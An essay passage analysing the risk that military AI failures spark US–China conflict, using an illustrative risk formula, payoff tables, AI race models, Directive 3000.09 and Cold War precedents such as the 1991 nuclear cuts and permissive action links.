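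Danzig says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. A simple formula can still show which parts of the risk a military can reduce by itself. Call the two rivals A and B, and let R be the chance in any year that an AI failure leads to a conflict between them:

R = pA·eB + pB·eA + q·eAB

In the first term, pA is the chance that one of A's systems fails in a way that endangers B, and eB is the chance that B's response turns this failure into a conflict. The second term covers the case where B's system fails and A responds. In the third term, q is the chance of a harmful interaction between the two sides' machines, and eAB is the chance that it escalates.

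The following numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose pA and pB are each 2 percent, eA and eB are each 10 percent, q is 1 percent and eAB is 20 percent. Each term is then 0.2 percent, and R is 0.6 percent a year. If R stayed the same for 20 years, the chance of at least one such conflict would be about 11 percent.

Even if A could remove all its own failures, only the first term would disappear. The risk R would fall by just a third, to 0.4 percent.

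A more realistic safety program might halve A's failure rate to 1 percent. If B hurries its systems into service and its failure rate rises to 3 percent, the three terms are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The total is again 0.6 percent, so A is as exposed as it was before paying for the program. B may hurry because it thinks it is in a race, a belief that Foreign Affairs (2019) described as more dangerous than actually falling behind in AI.

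The formula is only a rough approximation. Adding the terms slightly overstates the total, though the difference is tiny when the chances are this small. Treating the chances as fixed all year causes a larger error, because a crisis raises several of them together. Suppose eB is 5 percent in eleven quiet months and 65 percent in one month of crisis, which averages 10 percent over the year. If A's systems fail three times as often in the crisis month as in a quiet one, the average eB across A's failures is about 18 percent. The first term then rises from 0.2 to about 0.36 percent, even if pA for the whole year is still 2 percent.

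The formula also counts a brief exchange of fire the same as a nuclear war, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. A measure that lowers R could therefore be a bad idea if it makes a deliberate attack more likely.

### Which measures reduce which part

Testing and weapons reviews reduce pA, but testing has statistical limits. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 consecutive missions without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Danzig noted that makers of self-driving cars can test them on real roads, but military testers cannot fully reproduce what an enemy will do. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that any complex and hazardous technology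 can cause harm that nobody intended. In practice, therefore, pA cannot be reduced to zero.

Designers can also limit the damage from failures that testing misses, for example by programming a drone never to cross a certain line. Danzig's example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, which was programmed to shut down after a set date. But an expiry date limits only how long software runs, and Stuxnet had spread to computers in many countries by the time security researchers discovered it in 2010.

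Network defense reduces the failures that outsiders cause, and Danzig wants it done quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he argued that whoever first uses AI to defend its own software gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. A military that does this becomes safer and stronger, so it has no reason to wait for its rival.

He also saw a huge advantage in planting exploits in an opponent's software to deter it from attacking. Planting them could undo some of the safety gain. If B found such code in its air-defense network during a crisis, it might conclude that an attack was coming, which would raise eB. The code might also accidentally cause a malfunction, which would raise pB.

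A has a lot of control over eA, because it decides how to respond to B's failures. Second-strike forces such as missile submarines let A's leaders wait. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree filters out some false alarms. It also lowers pA, since a false alarm in A's own system endangers B only if A acts on it. Slower response rules, such as sending the decision to a higher commander, give B time to explain. In the example, halving eA to 5 percent would reduce R from 0.6 to 0.5 percent. This is half the benefit of removing all A's failures, and halving eA is probably much easier.

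But a ship that holds fire until a second sensor confirms a threat may lose the few seconds it had to shoot down a real missile. Nuclear submarines do not reduce this risk, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate, not the ship.

B determines eB, but A can influence it. A can lower eB by explaining its accidents promptly and keeping its drones away from B's missile bases. A can also raise it. Suppose A halves its own failures, but its new sensors make B fear for its nuclear missiles, as some Chinese military researchers already do, and eB triples to 30 percent. R then rises to 0.7 percent, and both sides are less safe even though A's systems are more reliable.

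A military can reduce the risk of a harmful interaction between its machines and another military's without the other side's help, because such an interaction needs machines from both sides. It can keep its drones farther from the other side's, or require a person's approval before they go from following to firing. It can also make its systems halt automatically, like the stock-market circuit breakers described in Foreign Policy (2018), but it may set the threshold for halting wrongly if it doesn't know how the other side's machines react. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that current AI safety methods cannot guarantee that the most advanced models will handle strategic interactions between countries reliably.

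A can do least about pB. Even if A eliminated its own failures and every harmful interaction, B's failures would leave a risk of 0.2 percent. A could remove that remaining risk only by never responding to anything that might be an accident, which would allow B to attack and call it a malfunction.

### American and Chinese rules

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last publicly revised it in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest a rival could read.

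That text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, mainly addresses pA. It requires realistic tests, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or return the decision to an operator. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the last revision, which did not change either point. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed drones. It also exempts from senior review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks. That exemption is reasonable because a slow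 defense against missiles is useless. But a flash war is most plausible in cyber operations and air defense, so the directive does little about q.

The directive may not cover software that recommends targets either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still read the directive's definition as covering drones and missiles but not the software that directs them, and proposes including that software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the directive's basic approach and tighten its terms. Probably neither change would have caught the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot was helping an analyst write intelligence, not choosing targets for a weapon.

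The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies its own directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That makes it hard to tell how well the Pentagon follows the directive, so the directive can do little to reassure Chinese commanders after an accident.

More is known about the Pentagon's wider guidelines for responsible AI, which date from 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.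 The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

The survey covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But the answers about monitoring are worrying, given how badly such software can perform in unfamiliar conditions.

The United States is trying to make military AI safer and deploy it faster. NSPM-11 requires both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." Since September 2026, a person has had to approve any AI-generated change to software functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That same month, Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS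 Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and that legal reviews should take ten days.

In his memo, Hegseth also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a weapon. This is reasonable, since soldiers without a defense may die while they wait for one. But a commander under threat will naturally think first of those soldiers, and may not consider that a system rushed into use could shoot down another country's aircraft and start a crisis.

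The pressure for speed is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a path to its Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and a new purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Project Agincourt's leaders have since issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents.

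China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. General rules on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, but state media described them only in outline. In a working paper for UN talks that year, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it were lethal, operated without human intervention throughout its mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that went beyond human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would not meet this definition, so the ban would affect few weapons that any military is likely to want.

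NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but gives no evidence. There is too little public evidence to support or refute this for China. The Communist Party has political reasons to keep important decisions with officers it trusts, and Chinese researchers have warned about relying too much on machines. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat experience of its own to test its software against. As far as outsiders can tell, American officials who claim to know that pB is higher than pA are guessing.

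### When restraint draws a reply

A state can sometimes reduce its rival's risks by limiting its own forces. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried that the Soviet government would lose control of its thousands of tactical nuclear weapons. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for a treaty.

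Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised similar cuts in tactical weapons, took more than 500 long-range missiles off alert and suspended nuclear testing for a year. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia. Bush used restraint to lower pB in the formula, which no amount of testing American systems could have done.

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method much like this, in which a state announces a modest step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond without demanding that it do so. The state keeps enough strength to defend itself if the rival takes advantage.

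But the conditions in 1991 were unusually good. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and the short-range weapons in Germany had lost most of their military purpose. Both leaders feared that weapons might fall into the wrong hands, and Gorbachev badly wanted better relations with the West. The promises also included no verification. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of them, and Russia still has far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States.

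Other attempts at restraint had less success. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing and the Soviets resumed in 1987. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own program. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and dozens of countries followed, but China and Russia did not. China did join the United States in saying that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, two years after the United States had said so alone.

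A rival is more likely to reciprocate one military's restraint if it already has little use for the capability and can see that the other side has given something up. Most military AI doesn't meet either condition very well, because both militaries want more of it and a drone with its automatic firing mode off looks just like one with it on.

Critics say that restraint hands the rival an advantage. CSIS warns that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But CSIS also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, so the evidence is less clear-cut than the warning suggests. The argument about learning is still a good one, because no test range can reproduce everything a system will meet in war. American restraint is also partly conditional.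 Some senior defense leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The added risk of a deliberate attack could outweigh the gain in safety. Suppose A reduces R from 0.6 to 0.4 percent by delaying a new weapon, but the delay raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by 0.3 percentage points. A is then worse off than before. These numbers are also invented, but a government has to consider both risks.

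The strength of the objection depends on the measure. Testing that stops a missile battery from shooting down friendly aircraft gives the enemy no advantage, unless it delays the battery's deployment too long. The same is true of repairing flaws in a military network. CSIS itself wants the Pentagon to assess how its autonomous systems fail and to gain experience with them in exercises it controls. The objection is much stronger against rules that make forces respond more slowly or keep them out of a disputed area. A state that adopts such rules alone gives up something of military value, so it has good reason to want the same promise from its rival.

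## When shared vulnerability makes an agreement worth signing

The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made the classic case for such promises in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union, although enemies, shared an interest in avoiding a war that neither wanted. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists two other aims from the book: making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war broke out anyway.

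The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors saw some subjects on which the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate. Schelling and Halperin made the bolder claim, for its time, that the two countries had a common interest in military policy itself, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) explained that existing military policies could not promise security from a major thermonuclear war, so it was worth exploring what enemies could do together.

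Schelling and Halperin worried most about a war that starts from mutual fear. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that wants peace may still attack because it expects an attack. Its preparations alarm the other side, which also gets ready to strike. Second-strike forces reduce this fear, and false alarms increase it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on the subject, Schelling and Halperin thought that enemies could work together to avoid false alarms. They also thought arms control could include adding weapons of some kinds, or steps that one side took alone.

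AI failures fit this argument well, since neither government wants a war that begins with a software error. But this common interest does not mean that either side will take a particular precaution, because each may leave it to the other to prevent an accident. Schelling admitted in *The Future of Arms Control* that this kind of relation between enemies was "still only dimly understood."

### One safety step in three situations

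Suppose a safety step, such as several more months of testing before a new drone enters service, costs each side 3 arbitrary units, which could stand for money, lost time or lost military advantage. Whether the two sides need an agreement depends on who benefits from the step. The table shows each side's net gain or loss.

| What the step is worth | Both sides act | Only one side acts | Neither acts |
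|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 2 to the side that takes it and 2 to its rival | 1 each | −1 for the side that acts, 2 for its rival | 0 each |
| (b) 4 to the side that takes it and 2 to its rival | 3 each | 1 for the side that acts, 2 for its rival | 0 each |
| (c) 4 to each side, but only if both act | 1 each | −3 for the side that acts, 0 for its rival | 0 each |

In version (a), extra testing helps the side that does it, because fewer of its drones crash, and helps the rival equally, because fewer drones stray across the border. A side that tests alone gives up 3 to gain 2, so neither side does the extra testing. If both do it, each gains 2 from its own testing and 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1, so an agreement would help both.

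But each side would do even better if it skipped testing while the other side tested. The cheat would gain 2 and the honest side would lose 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes cooperate anyway, because a state that cheats risks losing the other's cooperation. This works only if cheating is detected, and cheating is easy to hide in software.

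Version (b) needs no agreement. The step is worth 4 to the side that takes it, so each side gains by taking it, whatever its rival does. An example is testing that stops a missile battery from shooting down friendly aircraft. The rival benefits too, but the military already has reason to do the testing because it protects its own pilots.

In version (c), the step works only if both sides take it. For instance, they might agree on a radio signal that a drone sends when it loses contact with its operators. If only one side's drones use the signal, the other side's crews will not know what it means. Neither side has a reason to cheat, because once its rival has adopted the signal, a side gains 1 by adopting it too and nothing by staying out.

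The obstacle in version (c) is each side's doubt that the other will join. A side that goes ahead alone loses 3. If it thinks the rival will join with probability p, its expected gain is 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 75 percent. Two governments could want the same thing and still fail to get it because each is only 70 percent sure that the other will join. They need reassurance more than punishments for breaking the rules.

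Doubt of this kind came up in the track 2 talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Chris Meserole, who helped start them in 2019, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that each side has an incentive to cut corners if it is convinced that the other does not understand how AI fails and is neglecting safeguards too. Before the early meetings, the two teams exchanged memos on the ways AI can fail. Meserole believes the memos helped answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service.

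That is one participant's opinion, and there is no public evidence that the memos changed what either military did. They plausibly helped with version (c), but they would help much less with version (a), where a side that fully understands the danger still gains by skipping the step.

A government has to estimate the payoffs of real safety measures, so it can misjudge which situation it is in. For example, outsiders may overestimate how much a military gains from its own caution. Paul Scharre of CNAS notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the force. Commanders regard such losses as tragic but unavoidable. A military that accepts many accidents of its own may value extra testing at 2 where a civilian would value it at 4, in which case it will not do the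 testing without an agreement.

### Why the less exposed side refuses

So far the two sides have been equally exposed to each other's failures. Suppose instead that side B has little to fear from side A's drones, so that in version (a) A's testing is worth only 0.5 to B. If both act, B gains 2 from its own testing and 0.5 from A's but gives up 3, for a net loss of 0.5. B will refuse the agreement, although A would still gain 1 from it.

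Inspections cannot solve this problem, because B would lose even if A kept every promise. B has a reason to sign only if A's step is worth more than 1 to it. Telling B that both countries are vulnerable will not persuade it either, because its decision depends on the size of its own exposure.

A could still win B's agreement by offering a concession. The two sides together would gain 0.5, so a concession that left A 0.75 worse off and B 0.75 better off would put each of them 0.25 ahead overall. The concession does not have to involve AI. A might fly fewer patrols near B's coast or relax a trade restriction. But these bargains are fragile because a quarrel over the concession can end the safety agreement as well.

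The United States and China are unequally exposed. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones operate near California, so a stray American drone is more likely than a Chinese one to reach the other country's territory. But a malfunctioning Chinese system could easily reach American warships in the western Pacific and bases in Japan and Guam. An agreement may also burden the two countries unequally, since several months of extra testing could matter more to a military that is trying to catch up.

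During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately remained vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses, which left both populations open to retaliation. Neither government could expect to survive a nuclear war unharmed, so both had a lasting reason to avoid one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. No comparable arrangement keeps countries equally exposed to AI failures, and a leader who trusts his country's defenses to stop any system that malfunctions has less reason to make concessions in exchange for a rival's caution.

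### What models of technology races add

The payoff example takes the downside of safety as given. Much of that downside comes from the fear that a rival will get ahead during the delay safety work causes. Several researchers have modeled this situation as a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

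A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams and both μ and enmity, e, equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams and the same values, the risk is 80 percent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

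Knowing capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team race with e at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that finds out it is weak takes chances to make up for it. The risk is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. For moderate rivals in this example, with e at 0.5, openness is safer than partial secrecy. The risk is about 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public.

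In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states for a military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent if m is 20. The race usually becomes more dangerous as m increases, because giving up a little safety then improves a state's chance of winning much more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one example with high enmity, letting the states see each other's capabilities reduced the risk when m was below about 6 and increased it above that.

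Emery-Xu and his co-authors also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance during its own tests. Both states then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This is the problem in version (a) of the payoff example, and here the race itself creates it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge about a technology, at a pace that depends partly on chance. At each point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology becomes fully safe only at the third level. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but how much they mind losing varies from case to case.

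More enmity never makes this race safer. The effect of a capability gap between the two states depends on the weaker one. If the weaker state has almost no chance of winning even by gambling, or if it could accept losing, it waits. If it is fairly capable and desperate not to lose, it deploys a technology it does not yet understand. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the weaker state causes a disaster. In that situation, letting the weaker state catch up would reduce the danger.

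Making the technology safer can also increase the danger. In one low-enmity example, both states always deployed their most powerful version if each attempt carried less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above that level, holding back became a viable option for the weaker state, and above about 20 percent it became one for the leader as well. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make both states bolder and raise the total risk. Large improvements avoid this problem, because a technology that almost never fails is safe even when states use it recklessly.

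Newer models mostly deal with companies. UChicago Harris describes one by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors in which firms must divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in this model, splitting the industry among more firms moves resources toward speed. The same paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but stop if it is high. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together. This result conflicts with the idea that secrecy is safer, at least when the rivals are trying to coordinate.

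*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players responded to what their opponent had just done. This gives some support to the idea that a lagging state is dangerous, but a player in a simple game has far less to lose than a government, and no generals or engineers to raise objections.

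### How well the models fit weapons already in the field

The models fit best when a military is deciding whether to rush a major new capability into service, and much less well once both sides have the weapons.

Most advances in military AI give their owner a temporary edge rather than a war-winning breakthrough that might end the race. A better target-recognition program, for example, helps only until the rival improves its own, and then both keep updating. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states developing a next-generation fighter or tank are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. The same is probably true of most AI for logistics or maintenance. A system that could reliably find an enemy's nuclear missiles would be different, because a country that lost that race might be unable to retaliate.

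Armstrong and his co-authors assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Once military systems are deployed, both sides' systems keep running and either can start a crisis, so the version in which the loser's carelessness also matters is more realistic. The models also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone, but a faulty weapon often hurts its owner first. Stafford and his co-authors found that their main results still held when an accident mainly harmed the state that deployed the technology.

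Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for military AI. Arms races usually involve unusually fast growth in military spending, and one estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is old, and American plans have since become much more ambitious. Scharre instead calls the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. This description does not depend on the spending figure, and a security dilemma can last for decades without anyone winning.

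He also describes a case of corner-cutting that had little to do with a foreign rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

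An agreement with Beijing would not have saved those 19 people. A deal between rivals could do a lot to reduce corner-cutting in military AI if the main cause is fear of the other side. If most of it comes from budgets and ambitious managers, a deal would achieve less than the race models predict.

### Arguments for and against negotiating

People who want an agreement soon usually begin with the limits of acting alone, as Danzig did when he urged the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems. Some people who want American superiority agree with him. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Scharre and two colleagues at CNAS recommend pursuing superiority while also working with China on shared risks. They argue that accidents could harm civilians, escalate crises and turn the public against military AI, which would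 help neither country.

Meserole also argues for starting with two countries, saying that useful norms on nuclear weapons first emerged between the superpowers and then spread. An agreement between the United States and China would not cover Russia, India or Pakistan, but it might serve as a model for them.

The arguments for an early agreement are strongest for measures that benefit both sides and that neither wants to cheat on. They are weaker for measures that require giving up military advantage. A shared danger gives both sides a reason to discuss those measures, but it does not guarantee that either will accept the loss.

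A more cautious group thinks confidence-building is the most the two governments can manage. War on the Rocks sees little prospect of arms control for AI, but argues that confidence-building measures can even provide a warning, since a state that departs from expected behavior may be preparing something. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them in its own systems.

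This view fits the politics of 2026 well, but better communication does not remove the temptation to cheat in version (a). Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still both skip a safety step if taking it would hurt each of them more than it helped. People who favor confidence-building could answer that a failed treaty might leave even less trust to build on, which is a reasonable concern when so few agreements are in force.

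President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and he doesn't want to share America's lead. The best argument for staying ahead comes from deterrence theory. Wars can begin when two frightened states misread each other, but also when an aggressive state thinks its opponent is weak. Jervis contrasts the usual account of 1914, in which threats made everyone less secure, with Britain's attempt to conciliate Germany in the 1930s, which ended in war anyway. He also observes that arms control made its greatest progress when the Soviet system was liberalizing, which suggests that political change may do more than clever agreements.

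Allies complicate this further. During the Cold War, some American strategists did not want the nuclear balance to become too stable, because Western Europe relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first. Similarly, a rule that makes American forces respond more slowly might worry Japan. Jervis replied that limited fighting can always get out of control, and that this danger deters an attacker even when both sides' nuclear forces are secure. His argument is convincing for nuclear war, but less so for a drone skirmish that both sides expect to contain.

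The race models support the strategy of staying ahead only under some conditions. An enormous lead can make a race safer because the rival gives up, but a small lead over a determined rival can be the most dangerous position. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, and if Chinese leaders think that losing would be a catastrophe, the present American lead may encourage risk-taking that a larger lead would prevent. Export controls might widen the lead enough to avoid this, or they might only increase the enmity.

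Another argument against negotiating is that an agreement would bind only the more careful side. Americans who make this argument expect Congress, the courts and the press to hold the Pentagon to its promises, but see nobody who could do the same to the PLA. In version (a), a side that keeps its word while its rival cheats ends up 1 behind, when it could have stayed at 0 by not signing. The secret Soviet biological weapons program shows that this danger is real.

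Emery-Xu and colleagues provide some support for this concern. In their model, a state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters becomes less careful when it races against a state that cares less. But the careful state already suffers from its rival's carelessness, so it would gain a great deal from an agreement that actually raised the rival's standards. The objection doesn't apply to version (b), because a state gives up nothing by promising to do what is already worth doing. It is strongest against unverified promises to give up something of military value. Even then, anyone raising it has to show which side is more careful, and public evidence on the PLA is too thin for that.

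### What Chinese experts want and fear

Chinese experts who favor an agreement have different worries from their American counterparts. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) of Tsinghua University also describes the competition as a security dilemma, and wants both countries to stop treating AI as a struggle that only one can survive. Xiao argues that each should clearly define which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, avoid constantly expanding them, and work with the other on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and good practice. Xiao cites the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as proof that distrust does not rule out every agreement.

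But Xiao also writes that China sees American export controls, investment screening and blacklists as attempts to contain it and deny its "legitimate right to technological progress." A government that believes this may suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. A rule requiring expensive tests could look like another barrier, especially if American companies sold the best testing tools. At the Brookings event, Xiao said new sanctions had made even the unofficial talks harder.

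Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said that governments in cybersecurity talks spent years on rules for responsible behavior that nobody could verify, and ended up accusing one another of breaking them. He thought AI safety was a better starting point because it is more technical and neither country wants AI to get out of control. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua, found it useful to learn why the two sides defined terms such as "meaningful human control" differently, even where they could not agree on a definition.

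Lu's hope seems justified for questions that engineers can settle, such as how often a sensor mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. But technical talks may not be able to settle how much risk a country should accept to defend its interests, because that is a political question.

The weaker side may also have good reasons to remain vague. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang argued that China's ability to deter a nuclear attack had long depended on an attacker being unsure it could destroy every Chinese missile. More openness could weaken that protection. The same reasoning applies to military AI, since a military that explains how its systems fail also helps a stronger enemy defeat them. From this point of view, an agreement that requires equal openness from both sides would disadvantage the weaker side.

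Ambiguity can backfire, though. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The Americans still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. If China's silence leads American planners to believe in PLA drone swarms that do not exist, the United States could build its own in response.

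### Evidence that could settle the argument

The most useful evidence would be a record of close calls on both sides, showing whose system failed and who was in danger. If most of them endangered only the military that owned the system, each country could solve most of the problem by testing its own systems better. If many threatened the other side, or came from two systems reacting to each other, the case for an agreement would be much stronger. The record would also show whether one country is much less exposed than the other, and therefore likely to refuse an agreement.

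Records of why militaries skip tests would help distinguish the race models from the V-22 explanation. A waiver that cites a new Chinese weapon, rather than a budget deadline, is evidence that rivalry drives corner-cutting. But officials may mention China because it helps them get money, so investigators would need to compare the timing of waivers with what China did.

Researchers could check the argument for staying ahead against how the PLA responds to American advances. If a larger American lead discourages China, the PLA should delay or abandon risky systems after those advances. If China is a capable and desperate laggard, the PLA should shorten its testing instead. Chinese procurement documents might provide some evidence, because they show what the PLA asks for and how soon it wants delivery.

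Confidence-building would look more valuable if governments used the new incident channel to report failures that embarrassed them, and kept using it when relations were bad. China set a discouraging precedent in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

To test the claim that agreements bind only the careful side, researchers would have to compare what both militaries did before and after a promise. They would need to find out whether the United States accepted limits it would not have adopted anyway, and whether the Chinese promise changed anything in the PLA. Outsiders can make part of this comparison for the Pentagon, but for the PLA they would need information that China has so far had little reason to release.

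## Giving a rival the means to make its systems safer

Even without an agreement, a state can try to reduce its rival's failures by sharing knowledge that makes the rival's systems safer. This is part of what Danzig meant when he urged the United States to help its opponents keep control. In the earlier formula, such sharing aims to lower pB directly, where pB is the chance that one of B's systems fails in a way that endangers A. American restraint in 1991 lowered pB by leading the Soviet Union to take weapons out of service, but shared knowledge can also make the remaining weapons safer.

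Helping a rival make its systems safer works only if the rival wants to be safer and either does not know how or finds it too expensive. In version (a) of the payoff example, a rival that does extra testing gives up 3 units and gets back only 2, so it skips the testing. If the other side supplies ready-made test methods that reduce the 3 units to 1.5, the rival gains 0.5 by testing, whatever the other side does. If the methods reduce the 3 units only to 2.5, the rival still skips the testing.

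### Permissive action links

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop a thief or a rebellious officer from setting off the weapon. Some early PALs used four-digit codes. Someone trying one code every ten seconds could go through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so engineers later used longer codes and made the weapon lock up after a few wrong attempts. With six digits and, say, ten attempts, a guesser's chance of success is one in 100,000.

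A PAL does not keep a weapon from exploding in a fire or a plane crash, so other parts of the weapon have to do that. It also does not help if a president releases the codes because of a false alarm.

The United States first wanted the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for its own weapons. In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

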